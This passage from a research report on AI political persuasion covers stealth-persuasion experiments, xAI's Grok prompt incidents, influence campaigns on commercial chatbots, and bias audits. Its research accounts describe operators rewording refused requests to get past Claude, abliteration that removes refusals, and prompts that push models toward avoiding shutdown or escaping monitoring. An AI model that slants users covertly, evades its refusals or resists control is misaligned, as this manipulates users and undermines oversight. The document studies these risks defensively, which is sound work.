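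The number of false claims in a conversation rose faster than the percentage of claims that were false, because the model also made more claims. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about one false claim. Under the settings that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or between six and seven false ones. The estimated effect of these settings on opinion was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

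### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a further series of experiments, which compared leading models with human persuaders, most of whom could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which issues to argue. The models had no special training, only a prompt to use information.

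| Human persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and came within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

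Accuracy again mattered little to the audience. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccuracy therefore does a propagandist little harm during the conversation, although fact-checkers can find the false claims later.

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

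Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The data were reasonably compatible with a remaining effect of 0.4 to 3.3 points (the 95 per cent confidence interval). They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new decision to donate.

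### Changing beliefs through tone and framing

A chatbot can also influence people without arguing for a position. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on people in which a steering vector made Llama 3.1 70B act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers chose a vector over a prompt partly because participants could not override a vector through conversation.

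In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Steering strengths ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). By the end, people with the warm versions scored 4.93 points higher than people with the cold versions on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious and has feelings. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.88 points and not significant.

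Warmth alone may not explain this shift, since users may take a model's descriptions of its own experiences as evidence that AI has them. The study also compared warm versions with cold ones, so the difference overstates the effect of making an ordinary model warmer. But the study shows that a steering vector can shift a belief in people who use the model repeatedly. Attachment to the chatbot and the wish for AI companionship in future peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

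A chatbot can also shift political preferences by framing facts in terms of particular values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them with values that favoured lower spending and another with values that favoured higher spending. On average, participants' preferences moved in the direction of the frame. Some people whose values clashed with the frame became firmer in their original view, including about a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts. The study was small and exploratory, and another 178 people did not complete it.

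An earlier experiment, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), gave people a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which. Their opinions and their allocations of a budget moved towards the model's bias, whichever party they supported. So a slant can work without being disclosed or false. But in both experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure that people discussed it. A company that slants a general assistant does not have that control over what its users talk about.

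### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

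The chatbot's secret instruction was to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

They measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread.

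| Treatment | Effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

The interval for stealth persuasion just touches zero. Velez and colleagues still count the effect as statistically significant because they preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only whether opinions moved in the intended direction. Expressed as a yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the stealth effect is 1 percentage point and the overt effect is 21.

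Many people in the stealth group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, and by the end 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. The subject came up in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

### The effect on people who met the argument

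The average effect for the whole stealth group mixes people who saw a mention of basic income with people who did not. If e is the average effect on those who saw one, and the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then

0.034 = 0.60 × e + 0.40 × 0, so e = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057.

The zero is an assumption, and it is wrong if the secret instruction also slanted what the chatbot said about wages or taxes when it did not mention basic income. Part of the effect would then come from the other 40 per cent, and 0.057 would be too high.

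Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points. Their estimate was 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

By either estimate, missing exposure explains only a small part of the gap between stealth and overt persuasion. The overt effect was about 10.6 times the stealth effect. Dividing the stealth effect by 0.60 to account for missing exposure raises it by a factor of 1.7, so the overt conversation still had about 6.3 times the effect of an average person's whole exposure to the hidden argument.

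Both models on the service had strongly shifted opinions on basic income in an earlier test with single conversations, so neither the models nor the subject explains the result. The hidden arguments were probably too short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument saw it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

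Timing also makes the overt conversation look more effective by comparison, because participants gave their opinions right after it, while some had seen the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099. That group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive. If an overt effect of 0.36 faded over a month as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain, still roughly twice the stealth effect on those who saw the argument.

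A side experiment on the same service found an effect between the two extremes. In the third week, before the main treatment began, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half used a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half used a balanced version. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. The effect was 0.101 three weeks later, and about 0.03 and no longer statistically significant after nine weeks. The persuasion was hidden here too, but participants were already discussing the subject, so this experiment is the better guide to what happens when a user asks a slanted assistant a political question.

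### When people suspect a bias

Some users sensed the hidden persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the stealth group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary chatbot's users rated theirs, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also a little less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the study. Users of the overt chatbot were much more suspicious, by 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations on the same ratings, but far more of them changed their minds.

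An explicit warning that a model is politically biased weakens its persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it truthfully. Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by only 0.86 among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent), and a milder version reduced it by 23 per cent.

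People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. But the chatbot here was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs. A politician who calls an accurate chatbot biased could have the same effect.

A more neutral warning may work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in belief by about half (48.1 per cent, confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5) and did not significantly lower trust in AI generally.

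### Slanted assistants and purpose-built persuaders

A model built to persuade has a strong effect on people who will talk to it, and its owner's main problem is finding them. Participants in the British experiments were paid, and their conversations lasted an average of 9 minutes in 2025 and a median of 14 minutes in the first contest with human persuaders. Few people would talk to a stranger's political chatbot for that long without being paid. Posting steered text on social media avoids this problem, but the text is less persuasive than a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message. That estimate also comes from people who had agreed to read the message.

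A slanted general assistant already has its users' attention, but they seldom talk to it about politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 per cent touched on any political, policy or social issue. The company behind an assistant could raise its chosen subject more often or argue it at more length, but users would be more likely to notice. Slanting answers on many subjects at once would create more openings for persuasion but would also be easier to detect.

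The usual reply is that small shifts can add up across many users. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's voters use the same assistant, and it leads one in a hundred of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 0.4 per cent of all votes. Since each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, the margin changes by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter.

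Their experiment does not show that an assistant could achieve this. The estimate of 1 percentage point has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect. The experiment also concerned a policy on which few people have firm views, and opinions about well-known candidates are usually harder to move. On the other hand, the secret instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train its model to persuade instead of relying on a prompt.

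Timing also matters because the effects fade. A slant that a company introduced in the last days before a vote would have less time to wear off than one that ran all year, and outsiders would have less time to find it.

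## Who has slanted models, and what a published method adds

Outside experiments, people have slanted chatbots mostly by writing instructions. xAI traced two political failures of its chatbot Grok to the chatbot's instructions, and most of the influence campaigns that AI companies have exposed also relied on prompts. Chinese developers work under rules that extend to training, and at least one Russian network probably runs models altered to stop refusing requests. Researchers could have prevented some of this by withholding a steering method only if these people would have acted differently without it.

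### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about the names of HBO's streaming service and a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

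xAI did not name the person responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Musk often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white South Africans. Ball and Hackemann treat the episode as a deliberate attempt to make Grok promote Musk's politics, but the public evidence does not settle who ordered the change.

The May change failed as covert bias because it surfaced in conversations about wrestling and television. A change in February had been harder to notice. Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and its answers would have given users no obvious sign that anything was missing. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had altered the prompt without approval.

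After the May failure, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, block unreviewed changes and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. On 7 July, a code update had restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging.

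None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already contained, including hate speech. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, since language models are first trained on unfiltered online text (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The result resembles the spillover that Graham and colleagues found after fine-tuning, but here a few sentences in a prompt were enough. If xAI's account of its own failure is right, neither incident required a published steering method, and no publication rule can stop a company's staff from writing instructions.

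### Rules and refusals in China

In August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China brought in rules that require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and forbid output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann, citing a 2024 account by Lin, report that the regulator expects providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Providers also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with only 200 training answers, so a refusal set of this size would be ample for fine-tuning.

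Developers can also censor a model before and after that stage. Chinese engineers filter training text with lists of forbidden keywords, and the party newspaper *People's Daily* has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text. Another filter can check the model's replies. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Such filters run on the company's computers, so people who download a model's weights avoid them but still get any slant from training.

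European tests suggest that such a slant exists. Sarah Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek on questions about the country's security and concluded that the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". An intelligence service has an interest in exposing foreign influence, but Cook describes similar concerns in an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency.

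These tests cannot show that the regulator ordered each distortion. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models also give censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that language already reflects state control. An outsider who sees only the answers can hardly tell whether a slant was deliberate or inherited from such text.

Published research probably helped Chinese developers in a general way. Much of the work on teaching chatbots to refuse harmful requests is public, and the same training can cover political topics. But a company that can build a leading model also has the staff to adapt that training to new subjects, so withholding one more paper on steering would hardly have slowed it down.

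### Influence campaigns on commercial chatbots

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators steered Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with prompts, standing instructions and memory files that carried over between sessions.

A French advertising agency had Claude rewrite the same news stories in opposite ideological directions for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. An operator whom Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials used a "doctrine file" to give Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood across hundreds of sessions. In an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then imitated him in live conversations with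 his contacts.

Claude declined several requests from a Turkish company that was building a platform to manipulate Malaysian elections. The operators reworded the requests in blander terms and did not need to alter the model.

The operators usually supplied the slant themselves. In a Kenyan campaign, they chose the political message beforehand and used Claude to write natural-sounding posts in bulk, requesting 50 at a time. Most of the material in the nine operations drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations reached their widest audiences through established state media and broadcasters, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that the Russian Wagner Group had created.

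OpenAI has reported similar cases. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of likely Chinese origin that prompted ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. OpenAI also banned accounts behind a Russia-linked website with a "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favourably, and found that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

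Threat reports by AI companies over-represent prompting, because each company mainly sees what people do on its own service. If a campaign runs a downloaded model, the company has no account to ban.

### Campaigns on their own computers

The best evidence of an influence campaign using altered open-weight models concerns CopyCop, a Russian network that created at least 300 fake websites in the first nine months of 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow supported by Russian military intelligence. The security company thinks the network very likely runs "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, altered to stop them refusing requests.

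Several clues support this. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, and a television interview showed him with a script for running models locally. CopyCop's articles also contained leftover chatbot text, including a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The evidence for which exact models were used is weaker. Recorded Future picked two eight-billion-parameter candidates partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions to download, and the January 2023 cutoff does not quite match the March 2023 date Recorded Future gives for the original model.

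If Recorded Future is right, CopyCop benefited indirectly from published ways of altering models, because Dougan could download a model that someone else had already altered and posted. He still found the available models unsatisfactory for promoting Russian news, and by his own account asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune them on. He was looking for data, although a better steering method might also have helped.

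The altered models probably contributed little to CopyCop's success. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news, which made them look like real outlets. The network's most widely shared stories were fabrications, such as fake whistleblower interviews, that its operators prepared separately and friendly influencers spread. Uncensoring may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Some published articles included a chatbot message that the text to be rewritten was unclear.

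Other campaigns run models locally, but it is not known whether anyone has altered those models. ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose account OpenAI has since banned. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggest that the campaign went ahead anyway. The reports describe hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

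Producing propaganda with locally run models does not require a large organisation. *AI propaganda factories*, from King's College London, describes a researcher's test of an automated system on a powerful laptop. Open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 generated the material, and another copy of Qwen3 evaluated it. No outside company was involved that could have noticed.

### What removing refusals adds

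How much an altered model adds depends on what unaltered models will already do. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, allows a rough estimate by comparing how often various models produced misinformation and other harmful content in tests. One of the models, from Huihui AI, had undergone abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse by suppressing the refusal direction in its activations or parameters.

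| Model | Misinformation (%) | Harmful content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25 | 30.5 |
| Huihui AI (abliterated) | 80 | 74.5 |

The abliterated model would give someone who could already use DeepSeek-R1 a gain of 5.75 percentage points on misinformation (80 − 74.25), but 44 points on harmful content (74.5 − 30.5). Someone limited to Claude would gain about 74 points on both. These estimates are rough because the models differ in more than their refusals. A fair test would compare the same model before and after abliteration. Still, the estimates suggest that removing refusals matters less for propaganda than for other misuse, since several ordinary models already write misinformation on request.

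### When publication helps misusers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research does more to cause misuse or to prevent it. The framework covers only security, so research that fails the test might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

A publication helps misusers only if they would not otherwise have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other misusers. They must also be able to apply it, which depends on whether they read and understand the research, how much else they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. The people who gain most are therefore those capable enough to use the work but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

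Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60 of 100 would-be propagandists can follow a technical paper, and that ten of those could have worked out the method themselves. The paper helps the other 50. If 90 can use ready-to-run code, including those ten, the code helps 80. But if 85 of the 90, again including those ten, could get the same result with a prompt, the code helps only five.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude two common arguments for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds little to what is already in print. They want researchers to ask what policy they would like the whole field to follow. This is a good answer to groups that each use the others as an excuse, but it is less convincing for work already in print, because no new policy can withdraw it.

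Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, enough people work on a solution, and an effective fix exists and reaches everyone who needs it. These conditions often hold for software flaws, which can be patched, but many AI attacks exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and it would be hard to make them stop.

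Detection does not always solve the problem. Grover, a 2019 model that researchers built to write fake news, could also help detect it. But when the researchers discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. A propagandist with access to a detector could do the same with best-of-N sampling. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Steering methods differ enough that the security benefits and harms of publication have to be weighed for each kind of release.

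A prompt can already produce an overt political slant, so a new steering algorithm would mainly help people who want what prompts lack, such as fine control over strength or a slant with no hidden instructions to leak. They would also need access to a model's activations and some programming skill. A large AI company could probably develop the method on its own, so those who could use it only if it were published are mostly small technical groups with open-weight models. Defenders can use the same algorithm to study a slant or push against it, as Herbster and colleagues did with dishonesty. For most new algorithms, publication therefore seems to add little to misuse. Methods that reliably remove refusals are an exception, because other people can use them to make altered models that require no expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that even a paper without code often leads to further work of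 this kind.

Openly partisan text is easy to get. Tam used politicians' tweets, and Graham and colleagues had a language model write their economics answers. Publishing another collection of party arguments would therefore save a propagandist some time. A tested dataset that looks harmless and still shifts a model's politics would be more useful to them, because anyone who bought or downloaded it could send it to a commercial fine-tuning service without knowing how to design one. Services could easily share a central list and block exact copies, but a misuser could have another model reword the answers. Defenders also need such datasets to test whether their checks work. Whether publishing one helps misusers or defenders more depends on how well the data hides its purpose and how much it has been tested.

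**A reward model trained on belief change** is the hardest of the three for a misuser to replace. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. That is about 8,400 hours of participants' time, which would cost £84,000 at £10 an hour, excluding recruitment and computing. A government or large company could afford this, but most individuals could not.

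The finished model would be easy to use, since it only has to score replies. It helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than the leading closed models, so people with small open-weight models would gain most. That includes networks like CopyCop, although a scorer trained on conversations may not work as well on news articles. Defenders could use it to flag unusually persuasive replies, but a high score does not distinguish manipulation from a good argument. Audiences can't be made resistant either, because people who stopped responding to factual claims would also ignore true ones. Withholding this model would make more difference than withholding either of the other two releases.

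### Authorised and unauthorised steering

Defenders and misusers both want models that respond to steering. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the builders forbid. Safety requires high authorised steerability, and security requires low unauthorised steerability.

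Hoscilowicz tested how much a short addition to the prompt changed Qwen3 models' replies in 76 scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or escaping monitoring. One addition encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish a task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept human control. A language model judged the replies.

| Qwen3 30B version | Unwanted behaviour when encouraged (%) | When discouraged (%) | Gap (points) |
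|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| After instruction training | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |

The trained version was easier to steer in both directions. Training that makes a model easier for its builders to control can also make it easier for an attacker to control. The test used only prompts and one family of models, so it does not show how large the gap would be with steering vectors or fine-tuning.

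A company that keeps its weights private can partly separate the two kinds of steering. It can change the model, while customers can only send it text. It can also watch for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Once it releases the weights, it can no longer prevent unauthorised changes or revoke access.

Hoscilowicz discusses several ways to release weights while limiting such changes. Developers could remove a dangerous capability from the model, so that steering cannot bring it back. This is more promising for removing the ability to help make biological weapons than for removing political persuasion, because a model that didn't know partisan arguments could not explain an election either. Encryption could let people run a model without being able to alter it, but it is still far too slow for large models. Developers could also try to make a model lose its abilities when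 someone fine-tunes it, but for now this is at best a deterrent.

The distinction also leaves out misuse by the people in charge. Chinese developers are authorised to steer their own models, and the law requires them to. At xAI, the person who changed Grok's prompt in May lacked permission but evidently had access. Keeping weights private could have kept CopyCop from getting its altered Llama models, but it would not have prevented either of these cases.

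## How covert bias can be detected and corrected

A person who reads one slanted answer has nothing to compare it with. In the eight-week field experiment, users whose chatbot had secret instructions to argue against them rated it only slightly more biased than other users rated theirs. An auditor can detect bias better by asking a chatbot the same question about both sides of a dispute and comparing the replies.

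Phan, Kim and colleagues designed an audit of this kind for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They use a sentence about a speech to show why a single reply is weak evidence of bias. A model can write that the speech was well received but included controversial claims, or that it included controversial claims but was well received. Both versions state the same facts, and an editor could defend either. The bias is visible only if the model regularly ends on the criticism for one party and on the praise for the other.

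Some differences are much larger. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from abuse in churches to political authoritarianism. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a critique of particular laws and movements instead. Either policy could be reasonable, but the model did not apply the same one to both religions.

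### Matched questions

The audit uses 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The prompts for each topic request arguments that it is good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request. This produces 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of replies. The audit includes requests for criticism as well as praise because a model could praise both sides equally but criticize one more gently.

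A second language model then checks the replies against a list of 38 manipulative techniques in seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | presenting a group's most extreme members as typical |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | writing "death tax" instead of "inheritance tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | one side "notes" something, the other "claims" it |
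| Agency and causality | 7 | "mistakes were made" for an ally, a named culprit for an opponent |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | a "respected analyst" against a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | answering a criticism by pointing to the other side's faults |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | calling a question complex only when the conclusion is inconvenient |

Many of these habits are common in ordinary writing, so a single use of "claims" is not evidence of manipulation. The judge looks for habits that the model applies to only one side.

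### Even tone and even helpfulness

Phan and colleagues calculate two average scores for the model, Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency, both expressed as percentages. For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both replies together and marks their tone as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it marks each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

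A model can score well on tone and badly on helpfulness, or the reverse. A model that fills every political answer with caveats keeps an even tone but doesn't help anyone much. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this. It had the highest tone score of any model the researchers hadn't trained themselves, 48.6 per cent, but scored only 24.4 per cent for helpfulness. A model that writes whatever partisan text the user wants is helpful to everyone, but it slants each reply towards the side the user asked it to support. Mistral Medium 3.5 was nearer to this, with 82.9 per cent for helpfulness and 31.1 per cent for tone.

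| Model | Even tone (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

The second score also shows when a correction only looks like an improvement. Anthropic's website gives Claude a system prompt that asks for even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues added that prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, the model became more balanced, but mainly by helping less. Its tone score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

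Neither score shows which side a model favours. The tone score measures how much two replies differ, so a model that slants in random directions can score as badly as one that always slants left. The helpfulness score averages over both sides, so it can hide a gap between them. GPT-5.5's 76.3 per cent could mean equal help for both sides, or 100 per cent for one side and 52.6 per cent for the other.

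An auditor who wants to prove a lean therefore has to record its direction as well. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this by subtracting the score for the reply in favour of a position from the score for the reply against it:

gap = hedging in the reply against − hedging in the reply in favour

A positive gap means the model hedges more when it argues against the position. The same subtraction works for refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) audits how models treat countries in conflict with each other, and its judge names the country that each inconsistency favours.

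### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies have also begun to publish audits, partly under political pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 US executive order that aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government but did not make clear how companies could comply.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased replies than angry conservative ones.

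OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all replies would be 1 per cent of the political ones. The grader also scored each reply separately, so the estimate can miss bias that shows only when replies are compared.

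Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and how often a reply acknowledged opposing views. Phan and colleagues audited four of the same models and got very different results.

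| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic (%) | Even tone, Phan and colleagues (%) | Helpfulness, Phan and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 26.8 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 29.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 42.6 | 86.8 |

GPT-5 came last of the four models in one test and first in the other. The settings differed, since Anthropic ran Claude and Grok with their system prompts and the other two models without. But the rankings probably differ mainly because one judge looked for broadly similar effort and the other for any of 38 techniques. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with more dimensions will pass fewer models, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A company can therefore choose a lenient test and publish a high score without misreporting anything.

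According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish between good models. Scores are also hard to compare over time because Anthropic keeps updating the test, and older models' scores change from one system card to the next.

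### How many comparisons an auditor needs

Suppose that a judge decides, for each pair of replies, which side got the better treatment. An even-handed model should favour each side about half the time, but chance alone will produce some imbalance. An auditor who wants to tell a 55/45 lean from an even split has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5 per cent risk of accusing an even-handed model (5 per cent significance, two-sided) and an 80 per cent chance of catching a model that does lean (80 per cent power). In the standard formula, these correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.842:

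n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]²

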